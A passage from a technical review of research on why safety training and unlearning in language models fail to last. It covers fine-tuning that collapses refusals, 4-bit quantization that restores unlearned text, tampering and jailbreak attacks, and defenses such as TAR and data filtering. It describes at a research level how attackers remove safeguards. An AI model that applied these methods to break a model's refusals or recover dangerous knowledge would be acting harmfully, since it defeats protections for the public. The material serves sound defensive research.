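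*When Safety Routing Breaks* tested the opposite case, with the 100 Alpaca examples that conflict least. Examples chosen by the 2024 method raised the released Llama's harmful compliance to 53 percent, and those chosen by the 2025 method raised it to 67 percent, compared with 76 percent for random examples. In the version with 10,000 extra safety examples, harmful compliance reached 71 percent with the 2025 method's low-conflict set and 63 percent with random examples. Conflict can make the collapse worse, but in these runs the models collapsed even with the least conflicting examples.

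In October 2026, Wang, Hu and colleagues attributed the danger to how the model would have responded to the training prompts before fine-tuning. If it is inclined to refuse a harmless prompt and the training data supplies a helpful answer, training makes refusal less likely, and that effect may carry over to harmful requests. To test this, they rewrote Alpaca instructions to sound suspicious and kept the original answers. One rewritten prompt asks about the differences between two "malicious computer programs", and the answer is an ordinary explanation of viruses and worms.

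Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with LoRA separately on each of four versions of the same 100 examples. Refusal loss is the average negative log-probability, per token, that the original model assigns to "I can't fulfill that request." A lower loss means a stronger tendency to refuse. Each trained model replied to 520 harmful requests, and another model rated the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5.

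| Refusal loss | Training prompts refused beforehand | Harm score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.19 | 6% | 1.07 |
| 0.89 | 18% | 1.62 |
| 0.58 | 49% | 1.72 |
| 0.26 | 88% | 2.03 |

The model scored 1.01 before training and 1.00 after training on the original Alpaca examples, so the unaltered data did no damage. The damage grew with the inclination to refuse. The researchers ran each version only once, but the comparison is well controlled because the answers and the amount of training were identical.

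Training a model to answer harmless prompts it used to refuse may not weaken its refusal of harmful requests if it can fit the data in an easier way. In another experiment, the researchers put four alarming words into each harmless prompt. When the words were scattered through the prompt, the original model refused 91 percent of the training prompts, and after training it failed to refuse 69 percent of harmful requests. When the same words came at the end, the original model refused 94 percent of the training prompts, but after training it failed to refuse only 5 percent of harmful requests. In the second case, the model probably learned to ignore the end of the prompt, which let it fit the data without becoming less inclined to refuse in general.

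A check for gradient conflict might not have flagged the rewritten data. The researchers compared the weight changes from training on the rewritten and original prompts with those from training on openly harmful data. In the attention matrices they examined, the cosine similarity to the harmful-data changes was 0.14 for the rewritten prompts and 0.11 for the originals. The gap was wider (0.13 and 0.04) among the 5 percent of weights where the two runs on harmless data differed most, but finding those weights requires training on both versions first.

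### Drift during training

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, from May 2026, follows the weights throughout fine-tuning. Its researchers trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and took the resulting weight change as a "danger direction" *V*. They got a "safety direction" in the same way from a copy trained with DPO. During harmless fine-tuning, they measured how far the weights *θ* had moved along each:

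*drift = ⟨θ_t − θ_0, V⟩ / ‖V‖*

Training Qwen3-8B with LoRA on 5,000 Dolly examples quickly raised its drift along the danger direction to about 6, while its safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. Drift along the safety direction stayed near zero throughout, so the fine-tuning was not reversing the weight changes made by safety training. Similarly, refusal returned in the steered models of Glass and colleagues even though the edit stayed in place.

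Drift toward danger also appeared in two Llama models and on the Alpaca dataset, though safety did not always fall in two stages. The pattern suggests that a model can stay safe through some drift and then abruptly lose its safety. A developer who tests safety early in training could therefore get a misleadingly good result.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the damage to safety to accelerate during fine-tuning. Even if the first updates avoid the directions that safety depends on, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can bend later updates toward them. Under constant acceleration, the distance moved in those directions grows with the square of training time, and the damage grows with the square of that distance. The damage therefore grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. This applies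 only near the starting weights, and only if the theory's geometric conditions hold.

The drift experiment lacks an important control. The danger direction comes from supervised training on questions and answers, and the harmless fine-tuning is the same kind of training, so some of the drift may be what any such training does to the weights. The researchers showed that moving the weights along the danger direction makes the model less safe, but they should also have measured drift along a direction from a different harmless dataset.

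Their risk scores are better evidence that the direction matters. They scored each example by how much further its update moves the weights toward danger than toward safety, then trained models on groups of 1,000 examples from different parts of the ranking. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's harmful compliance rate was 80 percent after training on the riskiest Dolly group and 5 percent after training on the safest. For Alpaca, the rates were 66 and 0.4 percent.

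### Why the results conflict

The safest thousand Alpaca examples did almost no harm in one study, and ordinary Alpaca data did none in another, but a hundred low-conflict Alpaca examples broke the same Llama model's safety alignment in a third. Differences in measurement can't explain this. *When Safety Routing Breaks* had a language model judge the replies to HEx-PHI requests, while Wang, Hu and colleagues used a different set of requests and both a judge's score and a search for refusal phrases. After training on 1,000 original Alpaca examples, a smaller Llama model scored near the minimum on both measures, with a harm score of 1.04 and only 4 percent of replies lacking a refusal phrase. The collapse after training on the hundred low-conflict examples also showed up on two other benchmarks.

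The choice of measure affects how serious the damage from rewritten prompts looks. After training on 1,000 of them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave no refusal phrase in 94 percent of replies, but its average harm score was 2.8 out of 5, so many of those replies evidently gave limited help. Ma and colleagues found that safety judges agree only moderately about individual replies, so small differences between studies mean little.

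The use of LoRA explains much more. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, training the released Llama on 100 Alpaca examples raised its harmful compliance to 75.4 percent with full-parameter training and lowered it to 2.4 percent with LoRA. The LoRA result almost matches that of Wang, Hu and colleagues, who trained even fewer parameters, at rank 8 and only in two attention matrices per layer, where Zong and colleagues found little of the refusal behavior. Likewise, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on harmless data raised a small Llama model's refusal rate from 82 to 95 percent.

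LoRA doesn't protect a model indefinitely. The released Llama reached 44.8 percent after fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples. That run used about 25,000 examples, counting repeats, compared with about 1,200 in the main runs of Wang, Hu and colleagues.

Full-parameter training isn't always destructive either. When the drift researchers used it on Qwen3-8B with a learning rate of 0.000005, the riskiest group of examples raised harmful compliance to only 11 percent. With LoRA and a rate of 0.00005, ten times as high, the riskiest groups had raised it to 51 percent (Alpaca) and 71 percent (Dolly). The full-parameter runs that caused the collapse also used the higher rate. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that one pass over Alpaca raised Llama 2's harmful compliance from 0.3 percent to 16–24 percent at a learning rate of 0.00002, and to 32–46 percent at 0.00005.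 *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the loss of safety often comes from poor training choices rather than an unavoidable trade-off.

The most likely explanation is that the data matters less when training is more forceful. Forceful training disturbs the model so much that almost any data can break its refusals, and the drop in Llama's MMLU score suggests that this happened in the 100-example runs. Under gentler training, the damage depends on whether the examples train the model against refusing. An inclination to refuse the training prompts can't explain the collapse on random Alpaca examples, because the model rarely refuses such prompts. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that it refused only 2 percent even of 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful data.

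Nobody has tested this explanation in a single experiment. A researcher could train the same model on original and rewritten Alpaca prompts, with LoRA and with full-parameter training, at several learning rates. Stopping each run at the same performance on a useful task would make the comparison reflect what a customer would do. If full-parameter training on the original prompts still removed the model's safety behavior without lowering its MMLU score, overly aggressive training could not be the explanation.

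## Quantization and adversarial prompts

Quantization and adversarial prompts can bring back a suppressed behavior without further training, so a behavior that returns this way was almost certainly still in the model. The main exception is a long, optimized prompt, which can supply some of the answers itself, as Feng and colleagues calculated.

When neither quantization nor adversarial prompts bring back the removed behavior, the result is harder to interpret. Quantization changes the weights in only one way, so knowledge that stays hidden after it may still return after fine-tuning. A failed search for an attack prompt leaves nearly all possible prompts untried.

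### Unlearned text at 4 bits

The simplest form of quantization, round-to-nearest, stores each weight as a whole number of steps. For a block of weights, the step and the rounded weight are

*Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)*

*Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ)*

where *N* is the number of bits. If the largest weight in a block is 0.8, the step is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. A weight of 0.234 then becomes 0.2 at 4 bits and 0.23125 at 8 bits.

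In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) rounded the weights of models that had unlearned either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, two tasks from the MUSE benchmark. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent and NPO, each used alone or with one of two retain terms. The table shows results for the novels, using gradient ascent with a retain term that keeps predictions on retained text close to the original model's. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how much the model's output overlaps with the correct text when it either continues a passage or answers questions about the books.

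| Model | Passages, full precision | Passages, 4-bit | Facts, full precision | Facts, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 59.4 | 36.8 |
| Unlearned | 13.0 | 75.6 | 15.1 | 34.6 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 | 28.9 | 24.1 |

The paper reports that the unlearned model kept 13 percent of the target knowledge at full precision and about 89 percent at 4 bits. The first figure is relative to the original model at full precision (13.0 / 99.8), while the second is relative to the quantized original (75.6 / 85.3). Relative to the full-precision original, the second figure would be 76 percent. The unlearned model's full-precision score is also uncertain, because another table in the paper lists it as 23.8 instead of 13.0, with the same 4-bit score. The recovery is large in any case, since the unlearned model scored 75.6 at 4 bits and the retrained model scored only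 13.6.

Models unlearned with a retain term kept, on average, 21 percent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 percent at 4 bits. Two other, more elaborate ways of rounding to 4 bits gave nearly the same results on the news articles. At 8 bits, the unlearned models behaved much as they had at full precision. No targeted knowledge returned after plain gradient ascent, but that model had scored zero on everything, including the material it was supposed to keep.

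### Do small changes vanish in rounding?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to low learning rates and retain terms, which keep the weights close to their original values. Quantization therefore rounds most of the unlearned model's weights to the same values as the original model's.

Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, measured this overlap in a Llama 2 model that had unlearned the news articles through gradient ascent with a retain term. Its weights had changed by an average of 0.00003, and 83 percent had not changed at all. With a separate step size for each matrix, 99.94 percent of the weights rounded to the same 4-bit value as before unlearning. But 99.00 percent also matched at 8 bits, and forgetting survived 8-bit rounding in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so high overlap can't be the whole explanation.

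Rounding can preserve the average change from unlearning even when the quantized weights overlap almost entirely with those of the original model. Suppose the rounding step is 0.1, unlearning adds 0.01 to every weight, and the weights are evenly spread between rounding boundaries. About 90 percent of them round to the same value as before. The other 10 percent cross a boundary and move by a full 0.1, so the average change is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, the same as before rounding. If unlearning changes the weights by less, fewer cross a boundary, but rounding still preserves the average change. In a model with seven billion weights, an overlap of 99.94 percent means that about four million weights have moved by a whole step.

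The explanation is therefore incomplete. Rounding might make the change too patchy to work. With a rounding step of 0.1 and an average change of 0.00003, only about one weight in a row of 4,096 would cross a rounding boundary, and it would jump by more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The average over many rows would be right, but the effect on any one row would depend on chance.

The weights may also be unevenly spread. If the step is so wide that nearly all of them lie near the middle of an interval, few can cross into another, and the average change does shrink. This may have happened when Mishra and Mehreen used a single 4-bit step of 0.268 for the whole model and got an overlap of 100.00 percent.

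Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*. They think unlearning works only in a narrow region around the final weights, and that rounding pushes the model out of it. When they moved the weights of an unlearned model in two random directions, the forget loss changed much more sharply than the retain loss. If they are right, any change as large as rounding could undo the forgetting, even if it didn't move the weights back toward their values before unlearning.

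Quantization can also repair accidental damage from unlearning, which the sensitivity of the forget loss doesn't explain. In Mishra and Mehreen's experiments, unlearning cut one model's score on news it was meant to retain from 53.9 to 0.7. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the score to 49.0, slightly above the quantized original model's 47.7. Random changes to the weights don't normally repair a damaged model, so rounding seems to have undone much of the unlearning update, including its side effects.

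Researchers could measure the cancellation directly. If *t* stands for the original weights and *u* for the unlearned ones, then

*survival = ⟨Q(u) − Q(t), u − t⟩ / ‖u − t‖²*

is about 1 if the average change survives rounding and 0 if rounding erases it. They could also add random noise of the same size to the unlearned weights without rounding them. If the text came back, disturbance alone would be enough to explain the recovery.

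Larger weight changes help forgetting survive quantization, which fits all of these explanations. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and trained only the parts of the network with the largest forget gradients. For NPO with a retain term, this lowered the 4-bit passage score on the novels from 66.0 to 0. With gradient ascent, the same method also lowered the model's score on general trivia from 6.7 to 0. Barros (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, instead concentrated the change in LoRA updates. With gradient ascent and a retain term, passage and fact scores on the novels stayed near zero at 4 bits.

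### Two methods from 2026

QUAIL is also the name of Mishra and Mehreen's remedy. It adds a penalty that applies whenever the unlearned model's score for a token is too close to the original model's:

*L_hinge = average over tokens of max(0, ½ − |z′ − z|)*

Here *z* is the original score and *z′* is the new one, so the penalty is zero once they differ by at least 0.5. Mishra and Mehreen argue that a difference this large requires weight changes big enough to cross rounding boundaries. That doesn't follow, because many small changes can add up. If an output is the sum of 4,096 products and every input is 1, increasing each weight by about 0.00012 raises the output by 0.5.

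According to the paper's abstract, the method preserves forgetting at 4 bits, but its results on the news articles don't support this. Without the penalty, the 4-bit model scored 24.4 on passages and 49.5 on facts. The best of ten settings with the penalty scored 24.2 and 47.4, which is hardly better. The model with the setting that Mishra and Mehreen single out scored 35.0 and 49.7, close to the quantized original model on passages, and had forgotten little even before quantization. Two of the ten settings have identical 4-bit scores to four decimal places on every measure, which suggests a copying error.

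KUDA (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has much better results. It selects four neighboring layers that matter for recalling facts and trains only the last MLP matrix in each. Training turns the activations on forbidden text away from their original direction. To protect other knowledge, KUDA removes the parts of each weight update that would strongly affect retained text, much as AlphaEdit does for edited facts. The table shows scores before unlearning and at three levels of precision afterwards. The last four rows are percentages of correct answers.

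| Test | Original | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels, passages | 99.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Novels, facts | 58.8 | 26.7 | 29.3 | 16.7 |
| News, passages | 58.4 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.9 |
| News, facts | 63.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Dangerous biology, Llama-3.1-8B | 59.6 | 29.2 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
| Dangerous biology, Qwen3-8B | 74.2 | 28.4 | 27.6 | 26.7 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 63.3 | 60.6 | 59.6 | 52.9 |
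| MMLU, Qwen3-8B | 73.0 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 65.1 |

The forgetting held at both 8 and 4 bits, though the 4-bit models lost some general ability. Rounding alone probably caused part of that loss. On the novels, KUDA's score for retained facts fell by 14 points at 4 bits, and Zhang and colleagues found a 16-point drop in a model that had unlearned nothing. Fang, Zhang and colleagues did not quantize models unlearned with any other method. They also did not report how far KUDA moves the weights, so its success doesn't show which explanation of the rounding failure is right.

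A method can also survive quantization without achieving removal in the strict sense. A model retrained without the news articles scored 33.3 on the questions about them, because it could answer some from other knowledge or by guessing. KUDA scored 0.3, so it disrupts answers the model could have given without seeing the articles. The study's prompt attack succeeded against RMU but did not raise KUDA's accuracy above the retrained model's. The study did not test relearning.

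Another recent method, like KUDA, holds up under quantization. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (June 2026) compares its unlearned models with quantized retrained ones, which is the right baseline. It reports that rounding to 4 bits raised the fact score on the news articles from 19.4 to 28.8, still below the retrained model's 35.4. Some knowledge may have returned, but no more than a model could have without training on the articles.

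### Quantizing a steered model

Glass and colleagues did not quantize their steered models, but a calculation suggests that deleting a direction *d* should survive rounding fairly well. After the edit, the matrix's output has no component along *d*. Rounding adds a small error to every weight, typically about *Δ*/√12. Because *d* has length one, these errors combine to about the same size in each entry of *dᵀW*.

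Suppose the largest weight in each block is three times the typical weight *s*. The 4-bit step is then 3*s*/8, and the typical rounding error is 0.11*s*. Before the edit, each entry of *dᵀW* would have been about as large as *s*, so the edited matrix, once quantized, writes along *d* about 11 percent as strongly as the original did. At 8 bits, it writes less than 1 percent as strongly.

In a model whose activations contain 4,096 numbers, this edit changes a typical weight by only about *s*/64, or 1/24 of a 4-bit step. Most of the edit's effect still survives quantization because the changes all act along one direction. The size of a change relative to the step therefore doesn't determine whether its effect vanishes.

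The calculation assumes that the rounding errors are unrelated to *d* and that the original matrix wrote along *d* about as strongly as along other directions. It applies only to the weights. Researchers could easily test the effect on behavior by counting refusals before and after quantization.

### Does resistance to fine-tuning predict resistance to prompts?

Developers can't test a model against prompts that nobody has thought of yet. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied whether attacks on a model's weights or activations could stand in for such prompts. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn dangerous biology and saved eight versions from each training run. Adding one model published by others gave them 65 unlearned models. They attacked each with five kinds of prompt attack and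 six kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning, pruning (deleting weights) and disturbing the activations.

Each prompt attack had to work on any biology question, so the prompt itself is less likely to have supplied the answers. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly by the original model and by the best version from four of the methods.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
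|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |

The best prompt attack raised the original model's score by 5 points, even though that model had unlearned nothing. A 2-point rise in an unlearned model is therefore weak evidence that hidden knowledge has returned. The 14-point rise after erasure of language memory is stronger evidence.

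Che and colleagues compared the best prompt attack on each model with the stronger of two attacks that fine-tuned it on biology papers. The fine-tuning attack did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. They then repeated the comparison with attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, keeping the details of these attacks from the researchers building the defenses. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. Among models like these, one that withstands this kind of fine-tuning will probably withstand prompt attacks too.

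A model that fails under tampering can still resist prompts. Tampering almost completely undid representation rerouting, but prompts barely weakened it. Fine-tuning on biology papers gives a cautious estimate of how badly a model could fail, but it is a poor guide to which of two models is easier to attack with prompts. Milder tampering was a better guide. The success of disturbing the activations, pruning, or fine-tuning on Wikipedia text correlated with the success of the five prompt attacks. Only pruning and Wikipedia fine-tuning still clearly correlated with the success of the institute's attacks, and those correlations were weaker.

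This partly conflicts with the twelve-method benchmark by Fan, Wang and colleagues. In that benchmark, resistance to prompts was more closely associated with resistance to relearning the forget set than with resistance to unrelated fine-tuning. The two studies used different methods and different ordinary data. The correlations from Che and colleagues are also less certain than they would be with 65 independent models, because most of the 65 are successive versions from the same eight training runs, and all derive from one base model.

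The researchers also tested nine existing versions of the same Llama model, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation between the two. A developer can't use these results on refusal to predict how well a safety-trained model would resist a new prompt attack. For example, prompts that exploit the opening tokens of a reply can succeed even when a model refuses every plain request.

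### Steering that weakens a neighboring safeguard

An adversarial prompt can also expose damage that steering has done to a behavior it was not meant to change. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), Goyal and Daumé applied five run-time steering methods to four chat models with two to eight billion weights. The steering was meant to stop the models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The researchers built each vector with the aim of leaving refusals of harmful requests unchanged.

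The tests used plain harmful requests and 2,500 combinations of harmful requests with jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safeguards. The table shows results for a steering vector computed as a difference between average activations. "Accepted" is the percentage of harmless requests that sound alarming that the model answered. The other columns are safety scores out of 100 from a model trained to detect harmful content. Each cell gives the result before and after steering.

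| Model | Accepted | Safety, plain requests | Safety, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 → 92 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84 → 94 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 → 100 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63 → 81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

On plain requests, safety stayed about the same in three of the models and fell by 8 points in the smaller Llama. Under jailbreak prompts, it fell by 15 to 28 points. All five methods lowered it in all four models, by 5 to 30 points. General knowledge and mathematics scores mostly held up, so a developer who checked only those scores and refusals on plain requests could have missed the drop in safety.

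One of the methods takes particular care to separate refusals of harmless requests from refusals of harmful ones. It computes a direction for each, then removes from the first any part that lies along the second. Safety under jailbreak prompts still fell by 9 to 25 points. A direction computed from plain harmful requests evidently doesn't capture everything the model uses to recognize disguised ones.

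Goyal and Daumé looked for the cause in the activations at layer 20 of the Qwen model. Adding a jailbreak prompt moved the activations of harmful requests much closer to those of harmless ones. Steering the model to comply with harmless requests could therefore also make it comply with the disguised harmful ones. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a two-dimensional picture of activations that contain thousands of numbers. The researchers could test it by checking whether the jailbreak attempts that newly succeeded after steering had the activations closest to those of harmless requests.

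The loss of robustness may also not be specific to steering. Anything that makes a model more willing to answer alarming requests might lower its resistance to jailbreak prompts, and the study doesn't compare steering with fine-tuning or a system prompt that reduces needless refusals by the same amount. The results also don't show that every kind of steering weakens safeguards. Suppressing flattery, for instance, doesn't push directly toward compliance with harmful requests. A developer would still have to run the jailbreak test on the steered model, since its answers to plain requests would not reveal a loss of robustness.

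## Attempts to make removal last

Remedies mentioned earlier include distilling an unlearned model into a fresh network, unlearning along low-variance directions, and restraining changes to a reply's opening tokens. Other researchers have tried to train a model so that the removal survives later fine-tuning, to keep the model from ever learning the unwanted behavior, or to repeat the removal after every fine-tuning.

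### Rehearsing the attack

A developer who expects someone to fine-tune a model can simulate that fine-tuning in advance. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their version of this idea TAR. They first make the model unlearn a dangerous subject by an ordinary method. They then repeatedly copy the model, fine-tune the copy for a short while as an attacker would, and adjust the original so that the next copy will recover less. The objective is

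*minimize over θ: λ₁ E[L_resist(θ + δ)] + λ₂ L_retain(θ)*

Here *δ* is the weight change made by the simulated fine-tuning, and *E* is the average over several kinds of fine-tuning. The second term keeps the model's predictions and activations on ordinary text close to their old values. Sharpness-aware minimization, the flat-region method, protects against the worst small change to the weights, while TAR protects against the changes that the simulated fine-tuning makes, which may be much larger.

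Since *δ* depends on *θ*, an exact gradient would have to pass through every step of the simulated fine-tuning. TAR instead treats *δ* as a constant, computing the gradient at the copy's weights and applying it to the original model's weights.

The choice of *L_resist* mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried making the copy's loss on the dangerous text as high as possible. The model learned to make the loss rise sharply in the first few steps of fine-tuning, but the loss then fell as usual. Rewarding the copy for spreading its probability evenly over the possible next tokens worked better, and eventually hindered the simulated attacker throughout the run.

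They tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks per subject. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, with attack results averaged over all attacks. General knowledge is the MMLU score excluding the related subjects.

| Subject | Original | RMU, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, original | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
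| Dangerous biology | 70.5 | 64.9 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Dangerous chemistry | 47.8 | 46.0 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Hacking | 46.4 | 42.2 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

TAR kept the scores near the 25 percent that guessing would produce, but it lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points. It was much less effective at preserving refusal. After fine-tuning, the TAR model complied with 63.9 percent of harmful requests, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary model. Its conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

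### Running the same test again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested the released TAR models for biology and a related defense, RepNoise, which pushes a model's activations on harmful questions toward random noise. They used only the kinds of fine-tuning that the two original papers claimed the defenses could withstand.

Repeating the same runs with different random seeds was enough to break both defenses. For three TAR settings, the original paper had reported biology scores near chance in two and about 45 percent in the third. Qi, Wei and colleagues ran each setting five times, and the best run in each exceeded 60 percent. The original figures fell within the range of these results, so they were not wrong, but a single run was misleading because an attacker can keep the best of several. For the same reason, an average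 over many attacks is a poor measure of a defense's worst case, and in the version of the TAR paper that they examined, 20 of the 28 biology attacks used the same dataset with different settings.

The researchers also examined why TAR sometimes worked. In the runs that failed to recover the biology knowledge, the gradients were very large in the first few steps, and the researchers suspect that the resulting updates broke the model before it could relearn anything. This resembles the weakness that Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to avoid by changing the loss. Small changes to the training schedule prevented the large early gradients, and the model then regained most of its biology score every time.

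The knowledge was evidently still there, because the TAR model recovered much of its score when the researchers trained it only on the retain set, the text that unlearning was supposed to leave alone. RepNoise largely failed after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Without further training, one TAR release scored about 25 percent in the standard format, but above 45 percent when the question came in the model's usual chat format and the researchers read the answer from its full reply. The second release no longer had that problem, but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

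Qi, Wei and colleagues ask for claims about models to be limited in the way safe ratings are, rather than concluding that such defenses are useless. A safe can be rated to withstand an expert with a limited set of tools for 15 minutes. The version of the TAR paper they tested claimed resistance to up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps, and the current version claims resistance to hundreds.

### Searching for the worst case

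Hossain and colleagues designed their benchmark, TAMPERBENCH, to account for an attacker's freedom to try again. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defenses. They tampered with each model in nine ways, including harmless fine-tuning, harmful fine-tuning and disturbing the activations. For each model and type of tampering, they searched over 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth.

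The cap is there because a search for harmfulness alone can select broken models. Without it, one attack on Qwen3-8B produced a model that seemed harmful, but its MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59 to 18 percent, so it would have been little use to anyone planning harm.

The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for answers that are specific and convincing as well as compliant. For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. The undefended models with seven or eight billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger size did not protect models either: in smaller searches, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93. Picking the highest score from 40 runs probably exaggerates these results a little, but not enough to explain increases this large.

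TAR lowered the worst-case harm score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, the clearest gain among the published defenses. But before any tampering, the TAR model scored about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45 percent for the ordinary model. Eight points of that gap came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Since the harm score depends partly on the quality of the answer, some of the 0.12 drop may reflect lost competence instead of better resistance to tampering.

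Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves, each to three models, and got similar results. TAR lowered average harm under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defenses cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7 and 9 percent but still left average harm at 0.70 or more.

Many of these defenses were designed for weaker attacks, so the researchers also tried a short fine-tuning run in which at most 2 percent of the data was harmful. They tuned two defenses against this attack and then searched for the best attack again. Booster cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under the full-strength attack, the harm score was still 0.82 or higher with every tuned defense.

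The weak attack is closer to what an ordinary customer might do by accident, with a few bad examples in a large file. CRL, one of the published defenses, also reduced average harm after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, though it did nothing against deliberate attacks. Training a model to resist fine-tuning may therefore help a company whose customers mean well, but the evidence is discouraging for a publisher of open weights who worries about malicious users.

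### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer training a model from scratch can avoid the problem by removing the dangerous text from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology in *Deep Ignorance*, training several 6.9-billion-weight models on 550 billion tokens each.

Their filter had to use little enough compute to run on hundreds of millions of documents. They used a language model to list technical terms from 24,453 biology papers, then flagged every document that contained at least two of those terms. In the lighter version of the filter, a small classifier selected which flagged documents to drop from the last stage of training. The stricter version dropped all flagged documents, about 8 percent of the main training data and 9 percent of the data for the last stage. The classifier added less than 1 percent to the compute used for training, and the researchers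 saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The researchers also revised the test, because a program that always picks the longest answer scores 46 percent on the standard set of dangerous-biology questions. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a format in which the model rates each answer separately. The same flaw complicates the unlearning results, since an unlearned model whose score climbs from 26 percent to the forties after fine-tuning may have recovered some test-taking habits along with, or instead of, knowledge of virology.

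The filtered models scored at chance in the separate-answer format. They substantially resisted fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology papers over about 10,000 steps, which O'Brien and colleagues say is more than ten times what earlier defenses withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged but quickly undid representation rerouting, a defense that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text.

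The result on Wikipedia text is expected. A filtered model is very nearly the never-taught model that tests of strict removal need for comparison, so harmless data has nothing to bring back. The longer runs therefore measure how much training it takes to learn the material from scratch. The 305 million tokens used are only about 0.06 percent of the text the models first trained on, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run the attack could afford to run it longer. They expect the main limit to be good data, since the biology, chemistry and hacking datasets that they and others use as stand-ins for truly dangerous material cost over $200,000 to make. Nobody has measured how much data an attacker would need, or of what quality.

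Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using facts supplied in the prompt. When the researchers put a paper's abstract in the prompt and asked about it, the filtered models answered well. Adding representation rerouting made them fail these questions too, but no combination of defenses worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who already has the right document gains less from a model that can read it. A company that keeps its weights private could take advantage of a model's ability to use supplied text by giving only trusted users access to a library of sensitive papers.

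Trying to teach the model falsehoods about dangerous biology gave no convincing benefit over filtering. Fine-tuning on documents containing these falsehoods often raised the filtered models' scores.

Filtering the training data also seems to work only for removing knowledge. Other teams filtered out toxic and harmful text, and after safety training their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests can emerge without precise knowledge. Their hypothesis fits the difference between the two sets of results. A company that wants a less flattering chatbot would need to use another method.

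### Steering toward the trait during training

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* proposes preventative steering, a possible way to make the removal of traits last. Suppose a company has to fine-tune its model on data that would make it more sycophantic. The company adds the sycophancy vector to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. The added vector already supplies the flattery found in the data, so the weights need to change less to produce it.

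A simplified calculation shows the logic. Let *a* be the amount of the trait direction that the activations contain at first, *t* the amount that fits the data, and *c* the amount that steering adds. Training then teaches the weights to contribute *g*, where

*a + c + g = t*

When the developer takes the steering away, the activations contain

*a + g = t − c*

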